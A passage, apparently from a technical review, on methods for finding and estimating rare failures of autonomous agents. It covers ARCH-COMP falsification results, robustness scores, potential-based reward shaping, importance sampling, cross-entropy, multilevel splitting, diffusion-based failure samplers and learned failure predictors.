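The failures also transferred between agents, including agents with significantly different network architectures, so they were not specific to one set of network weights. Ruderman and colleagues suggest that biases in the distribution of training mazes may explain why different agents share the weakness. It is therefore worth trying mazes found with one agent on the next before starting a new search.

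### Results from the falsification competition

The clearest comparison of search tools comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in testing and verifying systems that combine software with physical processes. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) covers eight tools that look for violations of temporal-logic requirements. The test models include an automatic transmission, a line of five cars and a pacemaker. Some contain neural-network controllers, but the competition does not focus on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial.

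Many of the requirements are easy to violate. When the competition fixed the format of the inputs, random testing falsified 15 of the 29 requirements in all ten trials. The tools differ more on three others:

- AT1: the car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds.
- AT6b: if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 50 for the first 8.
- CC4: at every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch begins within the next 30 seconds in which the fifth car is at least 8 units ahead of the fourth.

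| Tool | How it searches | AT1 | AT6b | CC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Uniform draws | 0/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| ARIsTEO | Tests a fast approximation of the model | 0/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing, with a partly hand-made score | 0/10 | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimisation | 5/10 | 6/10 | 1/10 |
| ForeSee | CMA-ES on selected sub-scores | 8/10 | 10/10 | 8/10 |
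| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning with a score at every step | 10/10 | 10/10 | 8/10 |

The comparison is rough. ConBO-LS, for example, had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model.

A score can greatly reduce the number of simulations needed to find a failure. On AT1, random testing found no failures in 15,000 simulations, which by the rule of three puts the failing share of the input space below 1 in 5,000. Part-X, which fits Gaussian processes to the score and divides the input space into regions, found a failure in every trial, after about 30 simulations on average.

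A new tool called GLLMPro falsified AT1 on its first simulation in every trial. It prompts the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, given the requirement, the signal names and the scores so far. A reader can guess what to try from the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed". The transmission benchmark dates from a 2014–15 workshop, so it may also have been in GPT-5's training data. ATheNA's hand-made score for AT1 also pushed the search in the right direction, by rewarding high throttle and low braking, but ATheNA found no failure in ten trials.

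On CC4, CRLFal averaged about 44 simulations in its eight successful trials, and ForeSee about 523. CRLFal scores each step by how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation, so its adversary gets feedback before the run ends. Part-X found no failure of CC4 and estimated, at 95% confidence, that the failing share of the input space was zero to the precision reported, although other tools had found failing inputs. Its bound relies on the fitted model of the score, and that model can miss a small failing region.

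In 2026, no tool falsified either of two requirements. The first is that the pressure in a steam condenser must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) records that FReaK falsified it in all ten trials, with an average of 45 simulations and a free choice of input format. FReaK, which learns an approximate model of the system and works out which states that model can reach, did not enter in 2026. The second requirement, SB2, concerns a neural network built for the competition, and no tool falsified it in 2025 or 2026.

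### Where scores mislead, and what helps

ARIsTEO did worse than random testing on AT6b. One possible reason is that its score mixed revolutions per minute with road speed. A statement "if A then B" means "(not A) or B", so the robustness of AT6b is

ρ = max(peak engine speed − 3,000, 50 − peak road speed),

with the peak road speed taken over the first 8 seconds. If the engine peaks at 4,000, the engine term is 1,000, while the road-speed term can never exceed 50. The score therefore ignores road speed until the engine's peak drops below 3,050. Until then, the adversary can lower its score only by calming the engine, which tends to slow the car and so move it away from a violation. ARIsTEO also searches an approximation of the model, so masking may not be the whole explanation.

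Normalising divides each margin by a typical size. For an engine peak of 4,000 and a road speed of 30, dividing the engine term by 3,000 and the road-speed term by 50 gives 0.33 and 0.40. The road-speed term is now larger, so driving faster lowers the score. However, the tester has to know the ranges in advance, and they may be unknown for a black box.

Another remedy is to keep the sub-scores separate and let the search choose between them. Corso and colleagues describe treating this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like repeatedly choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The search tries each sub-score, measures how much progress it brings, and gradually favours the better ones. ForeSee uses a tree search to make a similar choice among the parts of the requirement. On AT6b it averaged 252 simulations, a modest gain over the 472 for random testing. This result shows that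 a requirement can be awkward to score without being especially hard to violate.

Taking the minimum over time causes problems even when every margin uses the same units. In the aircraft encounter, the score depends only on the vertical separation at step 3, so lowering the separation at step 1 from 300 to 150 feet leaves the score at 30. CC4 is worse because it nests a minimum inside a maximum inside another minimum. To violate it, the adversary must spoil every five-second stretch in a 30-second window, but the score for that window reflects only the stretch with the largest margin, so spoiling any other stretch doesn't change the score.

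Smoothing replaces the minimum with a function that responds to several moments at once, such as

−(1/k) · ln(Σ exp(−k · a_t)),

where a_t is the larger margin at step t and k sets how closely the result follows the true minimum. With k = 0.01 per foot, the aircraft encounter scores 13 instead of 30, and a small change in the larger margin at step 2 now affects the score by about 15% of its size. The price is accuracy. With five steps, the smoothed value can fall up to 161 feet below the true minimum, so a negative value no longer guarantees a failure. A tester has to check candidate failures against the original rule.

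Smoothing the score doesn't help when a requirement depends on Boolean conditions, because they provide no margin. For example, two transmission requirements, AT51 and AT54, require a car that shifts into first or fourth gear, respectively, to stay there for 2.5 seconds, and the car is either in a gear or not. ATheNA's developers gave the automatic score zero weight on both requirements and wrote their own, based on throttle and braking patterns they found by studying the model. With a free choice of input format, ATheNA falsified AT51 in five trials of ten, compared with one for random testing. It never falsified AT54, while random testing did so three times. A hand-written score can therefore perform worse than random testing, and writing one takes knowledge that a tester of a black box may not have.

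A near miss may also lie far from any real failure. A driving agent might always pass parked cars with 20 centimetres to spare, yet crash at high speed when a sensor drops out, in scenarios where similar conditions leave it a wide safety margin. Minimising distance would lead the search to the parked cars instead of the crashes. In the one-dimensional example, if the agent failed below −4.286 and the tester still rewarded high x, the chance of failure per episode would have fallen from 1 in 110,000 to about 1 in 6 trillion by the time μ reached 3.

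Chance makes this worse. Suppose one scenario always ends with a robustness of 5, while another ends at 100 in 99% of runs and at −10 in the rest. The averages are 5 and 98.9, so a search for the lowest average picks the scenario that never fails. Repeating each scenario and keeping the worst result would help, but would require many more episodes.

For some failures, there is no known way to measure how close the agent came. Corso and colleagues cite work on one such failure, in which a controller never settles to a steady value. Balkan and colleagues (2017) proposed several substitute measures for this case, including energy-like quantities that should shrink as a system settles and scores learned by neural networks. With each substitute, the search relies on an added assumption about what approaching failure looks like.

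### Adding the score to the reward at every step

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can receive a reward after each disturbance, so a tester can reward it for progress toward a failure during the episode, which is called reward shaping. The adversary may learn to collect these extra rewards instead of causing failures. For example, if it gets a reward whenever two aircraft move closer and no penalty when they separate, it can steer them back and forth indefinitely.

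Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping in 1999 that removes this incentive. The tester chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state s of the simulation, and adds

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If Φ is minus the distance between the aircraft and γ is 1, closing from 3,000 to 1,600 feet earns 1,400, and moving apart again costs 1,400. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs and leave

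γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

If Φ is zero at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s_0) remains, which the adversary cannot change. The best strategy under the original reward is therefore still the best. This is true even if Φ is badly chosen, although a potential that favours the wrong states can still slow learning.

Because of the same cancellation, all episodes with the same start receive the same total bonus, so shaping doesn't help an optimiser that compares whole episodes. It does help an adversary that evaluates each disturbance using the rewards of the next few steps plus a learned estimate of the rest. Using miss distance as the final reward gives every kind of optimiser a signal to follow, but it loses the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, and the adversary may then produce near misses instead of failures.

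In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage that careless shaping can do. They had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for agents learning to navigate small grid worlds, without requiring the rewards to follow the potential-based form. In a world where the agent must get past lava, it succeeded in 64.4% of episodes without shaping and 38.2% with rewards written in a single attempt. In a small room with a key and a locked door, success fell from 99.8% to 85.3%. These figures are averages over ten training runs, and the results varied widely between runs.

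One common fault was "reward flooding", in which the agent keeps collecting bonuses without finishing the task. In another, the language model misinterpreted the simulator's data. Good shaping could still help a lot when the original reward was too rare to learn from. In a larger room with a key and a door, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% after the language model revised its rewards using the results of short training runs. Much of that improvement may have come from better instructions. When Wang and colleagues gave the single-attempt version the same interface description and list of common faults, none of six comparisons showed a reliable advantage for revision after they corrected for multiple tests.

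These agents were learning tasks, not searching for another agent's failures, but the same fault can affect an adversary rewarded for near misses. Wang and colleagues flag a shaping reward as suspect when the average reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeed. A tester can make a similar check by counting real failures separately from the score. A high score with no failures is harder to interpret in a failure search, because the agent under test may be good at handling near misses.

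## Reaching rare failures through intermediate levels and reweighted sampling

An adversary guided by a graded measure can find failures quickly, but the rate at which it finds them is not p. The two standard ways to recover p from such a search are importance sampling, which reweights each episode, and multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Both also serve as search methods, because they must produce failures to count them.

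### Importance sampling

The tester draws n scenarios from a proposal distribution q instead of the normal distribution P_X, runs the agent on each, and computes

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(x_i) · c(x_i), with w(x) = p_X(x) / q(x).

A scenario that q produces 1,000 times too often gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is right on average because q cancels:

E[w(X) · c(X)] = ∫ q(x) · (p_X(x) / q(x)) · c(x) dx = ∫ p_X(x) · c(x) dx = p.

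This requires only that q can produce every failing scenario that P_X can produce. The variance depends heavily on q:

Var(p̂) = (1/n) · ( ∫ c(x) · p_X(x)² / q(x) dx − p² ).

The best possible proposal is the normal distribution restricted to failures:

q*(x) = c(x) · p_X(x) / p.

Every draw from q* fails and has weight p, so a single episode would give the exact answer. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) note that nobody can use q*, because its formula contains p. The tester would also have to know in advance which scenarios fail. Practical methods therefore try to approximate q*.

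In the one-dimensional example, the agent fails when x is above 4.286. The proposal can be a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, which gives a sample x the weight exp(μ²/2 − μx).

| Mean μ of the proposal | Share of episodes that fail | Episodes for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random testing) | 1 in 110,000 | 11 million |
| 2 | 1 in 90 | 10,600 |
| 4.286 | 1 in 2 | 480 |
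| 6 | 96% | 2,000 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 410,000 |

Moving the mean to the failure threshold reduces the number of episodes needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 23,000. Moving it further produces more failures but a worse estimate. At μ = 8, nearly every episode fails, but most of p comes from scenarios just above 4.286. The proposal rarely produces these scenarios, and they carry very large weights when it does. A high failure rate is therefore poor evidence that an estimate of p is accurate.

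### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns the proposal in rounds, using the score:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal and run the agent on each.
2. Set a threshold that the best-scoring 10% of the batch pass. If this lies beyond the point of failure, use the point of failure instead.
3. Refit the proposal to the scenarios past the threshold, giving each the weight p_X(x)/q(x) so that likelier ones count for more.
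4. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure. Then draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and estimate p.

Refitting means choosing, from a family of distributions, the one closest to P_X restricted to scenarios past the threshold. For a normal distribution with an adjustable mean, the new mean is the weighted average of those scenarios.

In the one-dimensional example, with x as the score, the first threshold is 1.28 and the mean moves from 0 to about 1.75. The second threshold is 3.04 and the mean moves to 3.32. About one episode in six now fails, so the third threshold is the failure threshold itself, 4.286, and the mean moves to 4.50. With 1,000 episodes per round and 500 for the final estimate, the search takes about 3,500 episodes. The first batch almost certainly contains no failures, but it still moves the proposal toward them.

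### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, does without a family of proposals. It writes p as a product of probabilities that are each large enough to measure:

p = P(S > L₁) · P(S > L₂ | S > L₁) · … · P(failure | S > L_k),

where S is the score and the L's are thresholds of increasing danger.

The tester starts with N scenarios from P_X and sets L₁ so that 10% of them are above it. The tester discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are N again, then makes a series of small random changes to each copy. Any change that takes a scenario below L₁ is rejected, and the others are accepted or rejected according to their likelihood under P_X. After enough changes, the population is a sample from P_X restricted to scenarios above L₁. The tester then sets L₂ so that 10% of this population are above it, and repeats the process.

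Five levels, each passed by 10% of samples, reach a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. In the one-dimensional example, the first four thresholds are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72, and about 9.1% of the fifth population fails. The estimated failure probability is therefore 0.1⁴ × 0.091, or 9.1 in a million.

If the samples were independent, each 10% level would add a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 · N) = 9/N. The five levels total about 46/N, so a 10% standard error needs N = 4,600, or 23,000 episodes in total. For an agent that fails once in 100 million episodes, eight levels would take about 58,000 episodes, compared with 10 billion for random testing. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for a related method, in which the computation needed grows with the square of log p, compared with 1/p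 for random testing.

Assuming that the copies of a survivor are independent underestimates the number of episodes needed. The copies start out identical, and each random change used to separate them requires an episode. With ten changes per copy at each level, the one-dimensional example takes about 190,000 episodes, which is still 58 times fewer than random testing. When failures are common, this overhead can make random testing more efficient. In a two-dimensional test by Sinha and colleagues, random testing was more efficient at failure probabilities above about 1 in 1,000.

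### Why both methods need a graded measure

With only a pass/fail signal, the cross-entropy method cannot tell which scenarios in a batch of passes came closest to failure, so it has no basis for selecting among them. Splitting has the same problem, because any threshold short of failure admits the whole batch. Both methods therefore need failures in the first batch to make progress. Moss and colleagues say this is why they could not use the cross-entropy method effectively on their runway detector, where the only signal was whether the detector had missed the runway.

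A tester can avoid this problem if failures are rare only because the failing scenarios are improbable. In the one-dimensional example, the tester could draw x uniformly between −6 and 6. One episode in seven would then fail, and the tester could estimate p to within 10% from about 2,700 episodes, using only the pass/fail signal. Similarly, in one of Moss and colleagues' two-dimensional test problems, about a third of the scenarios spread uniformly over the range failed, but random testing from the normal distribution produced no estimate within its budget.

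The method fits a Gaussian process to the pass/fail results and adds three scenarios per round: one where the model is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and a likely one inside the predicted failure region. On the runway detector, 571 of 999 runs failed, whereas random testing would have produced about six failures. The fitted model gave an estimate of 0.0058 for the failure probability p, but there was no independent measurement of the true value to check it against.

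Spreading scenarios out works only when there are few adjustable numbers. If a tester draws irrelevant coordinates from the same uniform range, each one multiplies the average squared weight by 3.4, so ten multiply it by about 200,000.

### Tests on learned driving policies

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to two learned driving policies on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of highway in California. One policy relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and the other also used camera images. Neural networks trained to imitate recorded human traffic drove the five other cars. About 500 numbers defined each scenario: the starting position, angle and speed of the cars, and 404 weights in the network that drove the other cars. The score was the smallest time to collision during the episode.

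The learned proposal boxed in the tested car and sped up the cars behind it by 20%. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous episodes as random testing. Many of these were sideswipes, because the simulator measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which made sideswipes score as more dangerous than front or rear crashes.

The method saved fewer episodes here than in the one-dimensional example. For the lidar policy, at the strictest definition of danger, 100,000 episodes from the proposal gave an estimate of 19.8 in a million with a standard error of 8.9, compared with 14.1 for 100,000 random episodes. But training the proposal had taken another 500,000 episodes, and random testing with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 4.5. O'Kelly and colleagues used this policy mainly to tune the method, then kept the tuned selection fraction for the camera policy. Training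 for the camera policy took only 20,000 episodes. With 50,000 test episodes, the standard error was 18 in a million, compared with 46 for random testing, so the method saved episodes even with training included.

Sinha and colleagues replaced the hard thresholds of splitting with a gradual penalty. The density at level k is proportional to

p_X(x) · exp(−β_k · h(x)),

where h(x) is how far the score falls short of failure, and is 0 for a failure. With β₀ = 0 this is the normal distribution, and raising β concentrates it on failures. The method, called neural bridge sampling, also uses the gradient of the score with respect to the scenario to choose its random changes. A neural network then warps each level's distribution towards a standard normal one, which makes neighbouring levels overlap more and their ratio easier to estimate.

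They compared four methods on several systems, each with the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations. The table converts their results into the typical error of an estimate, as a percentage of p.

| System | p | Random testing | Splitting | Bridge sampling, no warping | Bridge sampling, with warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1 in 62,000 | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket landing | 1 in 43,000 | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
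| Racing agent A | about 1 in 40,000 | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing agent B | about 1 in 105,000 | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

In the mountain car task, a neural network drives an underpowered car up a hill. Other researchers had proved that this network earns the required reward from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the network sometimes failed. Splitting did worse than random testing here because the failing scenarios form a thin, sharply curved region, and small random changes to a scenario tend to move it out of that region.

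The two racing agents use images to drive on randomly generated tracks, each described by 24 numbers. Their average rewards were almost equal, at 903 and 899, but agent A was about 2.6 times as likely as the other to score 150 or less. Neural bridge sampling could detect this difference, but random testing with the same budget could not. The racing simulator supplied no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues took them from a Gaussian process fitted to the score. The errors given for the racing agents measure only the variation between trials, because the true values were still uncertain after 2 million random runs.

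### Weights in many dimensions

Small errors in many irrelevant coordinates make the weights very uneven, and a tester might not notice. In the earlier example, the proposal is off by half a standard deviation in each of 100 such coordinates. The average weight is 1, but the median is about 0.000004, and half of the average comes from draws that occur less than once in 3 million. A run of several thousand episodes will almost certainly contain none of them. The estimate and its standard error will usually both be far too low, because the tester computes them from the same draws.

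A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals n when all n draws have equal weight and falls towards 1 when a single draw dominates. It is calculated only from the weights of the sampled draws, so it too can miss the problem. O'Kelly and colleagues limited the importance weights by allowing the proposal to shift the mean of each of the 404 network weights by at most 0.01. This also kept the other drivers' behaviour realistic, but it limits how much more often failures can occur.

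Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, divide the problem by time step. A small neural network takes the current state of the simulator and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance. The weight of an episode is the product of the weights at each step,

w = Π d(x_t | s_t) / q(x_t | s_t),

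where d is the normal distribution of disturbances in state s_t. Errors still multiply over a long episode, but the proposal can now push hard only at the moments that matter. On a simulated F-16 with an autopilot that avoids the ground, the trained proposal increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the autopilot began to pull up. This delayed the manoeuvre and caused more crashes.

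Training the network also depended on a graded measure, because the Markov chain it used would reject every passing episode if the target were strictly pass or fail. The target was therefore a smooth function of the score. The table shows the average size of the error, as a percentage of p, over ten trials of 50,000 simulations each.

| System | p | Disturbances per episode | Random testing | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
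|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 in 51,000 | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 1 in 17,000 | 500 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1 in 45,000 | 40 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 | 1 in 15,000 | 1,200 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The reference values came from 10 million random simulations. For the pendulum, these produced about 200 failures, which leaves an uncertainty of about 7%, so an error of 6% is about the smallest this comparison can detect. At least three of the four controllers follow hand-written rules, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

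### Estimates that miss a failure mode

A failure mode is a group of failures that share a cause, and an agent may have several. Suppose the agent in the one-dimensional example also fails when x is below −4.286, which doubles p to 18.2 in a million. After 480 episodes, a tester who uses the proposal centred on 4.286 will still estimate p at about 9.1 in a million, with a standard error of 10%. The tester can't tell from the data that this estimate is half the true value.

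Importance sampling is still unbiased, because the proposal can produce an x below −4.286. It does so only about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ draws, and the weight is then about a trillion. The true standard deviation of a single weighted outcome is about 6,900, but the tester's estimate from the draws is about 0.00002. A proposal that draws half its scenarios around 4.286 and half around −4.286 would estimate the full p to within 10% in the same 480 episodes, but the tester has to know that the second region exists.

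Delecki and colleagues observed this on the pendulum, which can fall to the left or the right. The cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were on average 54% too low, with a spread of only 5 percentage points across trials, so repeating the test would have increased confidence in a wrong answer. Random testing's estimates were also too low, by 39% on average, but their spread was 99 points, so anyone who repeated the test would have seen they were unreliable.

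Moss and colleagues tested how exploration affects the search on a problem with two separate failure regions, one less likely than the other, using 90 runs per search. A version of their method that sampled only from predicted failure regions found failures in 71% of its runs, the highest rate, but its estimate of p was off by 22%. A version that only explored uncertain places found failures in 4% of its runs, and its estimate was off by 4%. Using all three selection rules together gave an error of 3.6%, while refining the boundary alone gave an error of 94%.

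Drawing a tenth of the scenarios from the normal distribution P_X is a partial safeguard. It caps every weight at 10, so a single failure in a missed region cannot badly distort the estimate. But the missed region in the one-dimensional example would still appear only once in 1.1 million episodes. Splitting can also lose a mode if the scenarios that lead to it score poorly at an early threshold and are not copied.

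### Diffusion models of the failure distribution

One reason for missed modes is that a single normal distribution has only one peak. Recent work instead uses diffusion models, the type of neural network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, producing samples that resemble its training data. It can represent distributions with several separate peaks in hundreds of dimensions.

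Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, trained a diffusion model to generate whole sequences of disturbances. The model takes as input a target score for how close the agent comes to failure. Its training data start as random samples. In each round, the tester requests sequences with scores between the current threshold and failure, runs the agent on them, and adds the results to the data. The threshold then moves to the score that the best 30% to 50% of the new sequences reach, and the model trains on the sequences that meet the previous round's threshold. As in the cross-entropy method, the first rounds need no failures, but they need a graded score that shows which runs came closer to failure.

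The hardest of Delecki and colleagues' five tests was a simulated lunar lander with 400 disturbances per episode, which missed its landing pad about once in 1.8 million episodes. For comparison, they collected 1,000 failures by random testing, which took 2 billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. They then measured coverage, the share of these failures that had a generated sample close by.

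| Method | Lander: failure rate | Lander: coverage | F-16: failure rate | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| Cross-entropy method, two peaks | 0% | none | 42% | 34% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |

Adaptive stress testing, which here used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to search for the most likely failure, made the lander fail more often than the diffusion model did, but its failures were nearly all alike. It would be the better choice for a tester who needs one failure to debug, while the diffusion model would better show the different ways the lander can fail. The diffusion model used 100,000 simulations on each of these two systems. Its samples alone do not give an estimate of p, because importance sampling also requires the probability with which the model generates each sample.

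Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended the method to a car crossing an intersection, with the starting positions and speeds as an extra input. The disturbances were errors in the car's measurements of one other vehicle. When that vehicle came from the south, random testing took 707 million simulations to produce 1,028 collisions. The researchers set the sensor noise high enough to get a reasonable number of collisions, so the failure rates do not reflect those with a real sensor.

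Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the four directions the other vehicle could come from. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that in a similar intersection test with one model for all four directions, an imbalance between them led the model to overlook failures from some. In the random tests by Wang and colleagues, collisions were about 520 times as common with a vehicle from the north as with one from the south, so a pooled set of random failures would contain hardly any from the south. Separate models solved this problem because the testers already knew which cases to separate, but they would not help with a failure mode that nobody had thought to model separately.

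## Learning where the agent fails from weaker versions of it

The cross-entropy method and splitting need a graded measure of failure, but Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, presented a method at ICLR 2019 that works without one. Their humanoid agent had fallen far more often earlier in training than it did once finished, and training had already produced those episodes. They trained a model on the earlier falls and used it to choose starting poses for the finished agent. They call this a continuation approach because it learns from an easier version of the problem and applies the result to the hard one.

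### The failure predictor

Each training episode supplies a scenario x, an outcome C and a description θ of the agent that ran it. (The gradient formulas above used θ for the adversary's adjustable numbers instead.) In the simplest case, θ is the training step as a fraction of the whole run. The humanoid's training also added random noise of several strengths to the agent's actions to make it explore, so θ includes the noise strength too. A good agent falls more often with noisy actions, so its noisy copies also serve as weaker agents to learn from.

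The failure predictor f(x, θ), which the paper calls an AVF, estimates the chance that version θ of the agent fails in scenario x. Fitting it is an ordinary classification problem. Uesato and colleagues used episodes from the agent's training, so they didn't have to run extra ones to collect data. They left out the start of training, when the agent failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for the driving agent and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

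For driving, the predictor was a small neural network with four layers of 32 units. Even the training record contained few falls by the better humanoids, so there they used a method that compares each new pose with its 32 nearest neighbours in the record. Neighbour i gets a weight w_i that shrinks with distance, and the predicted risk is

(b + sum of w_i over neighbours that fell) / (2b + sum of all w_i),

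where b is a small number set during training. If a pose resembles nothing in the record, all the weights are close to zero and the prediction is close to 1/2. That is a very high risk for an agent that hardly ever falls, so the predictor treats unfamiliar poses as dangerous.

A simplified example in the paper shows why old failures can help. Suppose the risk splits into two factors,

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

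where g measures how dangerous the scenario is and h how fragile the agent is. If an early version fails once in 100 episodes and the final one once in 110,000, the early version produces 1,100 times as many failures per episode. If learning g to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of failures, the early version supplies them in 1,100 times fewer episodes.

The early version reveals little about h for the final agent, but a failure search doesn't require h. It only requires ranking scenarios by how dangerous they are, so errors that preserve the ranking are harmless. If g is 0.8 for a hairpin and 0.01 for a gentle bend, the hairpin is 80 times as dangerous for every version of the agent. A predictor that overestimates h a thousandfold still ranks the hairpin above the gentle bend.

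Real agents do not split so neatly. An agent may master hairpins before long curves, which changes the ranking during training. Including θ as an input lets the predictor learn such changes, provided the record contains enough failures from later versions.

### Searching with the predictor

Repeating the most dangerous scenario is the fastest search only with a perfect predictor. With an imperfect one, the scenario with the highest predicted risk may simply be the predictor's worst mistake, and repeating it could waste the whole budget. Finding the maximum over all possible scenarios may also be hard. Uesato and colleagues therefore use a simpler procedure:

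1. Draw n scenarios from their normal distribution P_X.
2. Run the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk.
3. If the agent passes, draw n new scenarios and repeat.

Fresh draws keep the tests varied. Scoring a scenario with the predictor is much cheaper than running an episode, so n can be large.

The choice of n limits how much the search can raise the failure rate. The chosen scenario is one of n ordinary draws, so its average chance of failure is at most the sum of theirs, n · p. With n = 1,000, even a perfect predictor can raise the failure rate at most a thousandfold. A larger n raises this limit, but it also concentrates the search on the scenarios with the highest predicted chance of failure, whether or not those predictions are accurate.

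Uesato and colleagues used n = 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid, and did not tune n. They later tried values ten times smaller and ten times larger.

| Task | n | Median episodes to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 | 23 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving | 10,000 | 3 |
| Humanoid | 1,000 | 173 |
| Humanoid | 10,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid | 100,000 | 11 |

More selection raised the failure rate every time, but with diminishing returns. On the humanoid, n = 1,000 raised it by a factor of about 640, roughly two-thirds of the maximum, while n = 100,000 raised it by a factor of about 10,000, only a tenth of the maximum. Returns may diminish because the predictor ranks the riskiest poses less reliably, or because the agent fails only some of the time even from those poses.

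### Estimating the failure probability

The same predictor can supply the proposal distribution for importance sampling. The usual distribution of scenarios, restricted to failures, is the best proposal only if the scenario alone determines the outcome. In the two tasks here, the same scenario can end in a pass or a failure, so a different proposal is best.

Write f(x) for the agent's true chance of failure in scenario x. If the tester draws scenarios from q, one weighted outcome is U = w(x) · C, with w = p_X/q. Since C is 0 or 1, C² equals C, and its average in scenario x is f(x). The mean square of U is therefore

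E[U²] = ∫ p_X(x)² · f(x) / q(x) dx.

The average of U is p for every valid q, so the q that minimises E[U²] also minimises the variance. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a floor:

(∫ p_X · √f dx)² ≤ ∫ (p_X² · f / q) dx · ∫ q dx = E[U²],

because q integrates to 1. The two sides are equal when q is proportional to p_X · √f. The best proposal is therefore

q*(x) = p_X(x) · √f(x) / E[√f(X)].

If every scenario has a certain outcome, f is always 0 or 1, the square root changes nothing, and the earlier result returns.

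The square root shifts draws toward scenarios that fail only some of the time. Suppose one scenario in 100,000 always ends in failure, and one in 1,000 ends in failure 1% of the time. Each kind contributes 1 in 100,000 to p, so a proposal proportional to f would split its draws equally between them. The best proposal gives 91% of its draws to the kind that fails 1% of the time, because the tester learns nothing new by repeating a scenario that always fails. Reaching a 10% standard error takes 4,950 episodes with the equal split, 2,925 with the best proposal, and about 5 million with random testing.

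To draw from this proposal, the tester draws x from P_X and keeps it with probability √f(x), using the predictor's value for f. The agent runs only on the scenarios that the tester keeps. After T episodes, the estimate is

p̂ = Z · (1/T) · Σ C_t / √f(x_t),

where Z is the average of √f over a large number of ordinary draws. Computing Z takes predictions but no episodes.

Multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change the estimate, because the change in Z cancels the change in the other terms. The estimator, like the search, can therefore tolerate an error in the overall level of risk. However, its efficiency depends on the ratios between predictions, not just their order. Uesato and colleagues also allow exponents other than 1/2. A larger exponent may suit a predictor that overestimates risk, and a smaller one a predictor that underestimates it. Either way, the estimate is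 unbiased as long as every scenario that can fail has a predicted risk above zero.

### Results for the driver and the humanoid

The driving agent controlled a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The humanoid, simulated in MuJoCo, had to stand and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. Its starting poses came from successful runs by another agent, so recovery was possible. Uesato and colleagues trained five agents for each task and compared three searches. The table gives the average number of episodes to a failure, with the median of the five agents first and the range in brackets.

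| Search | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Replay of training failures | same as random testing | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |

The median saving in episodes was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid, which had trained on about 275,000 episodes. Random testing took 2.7 hours on average to find a crash by the driving agent, while the predictor's search took 1.1 minutes. Including the five minutes needed to train the predictor, the search was still 27 times faster. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours and the predictor's search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes of training. That is a 61-fold saving in time, much smaller than the saving in episodes because most of the time went to training the predictor. A tester who wants many failures can spread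 the training time over all of them.

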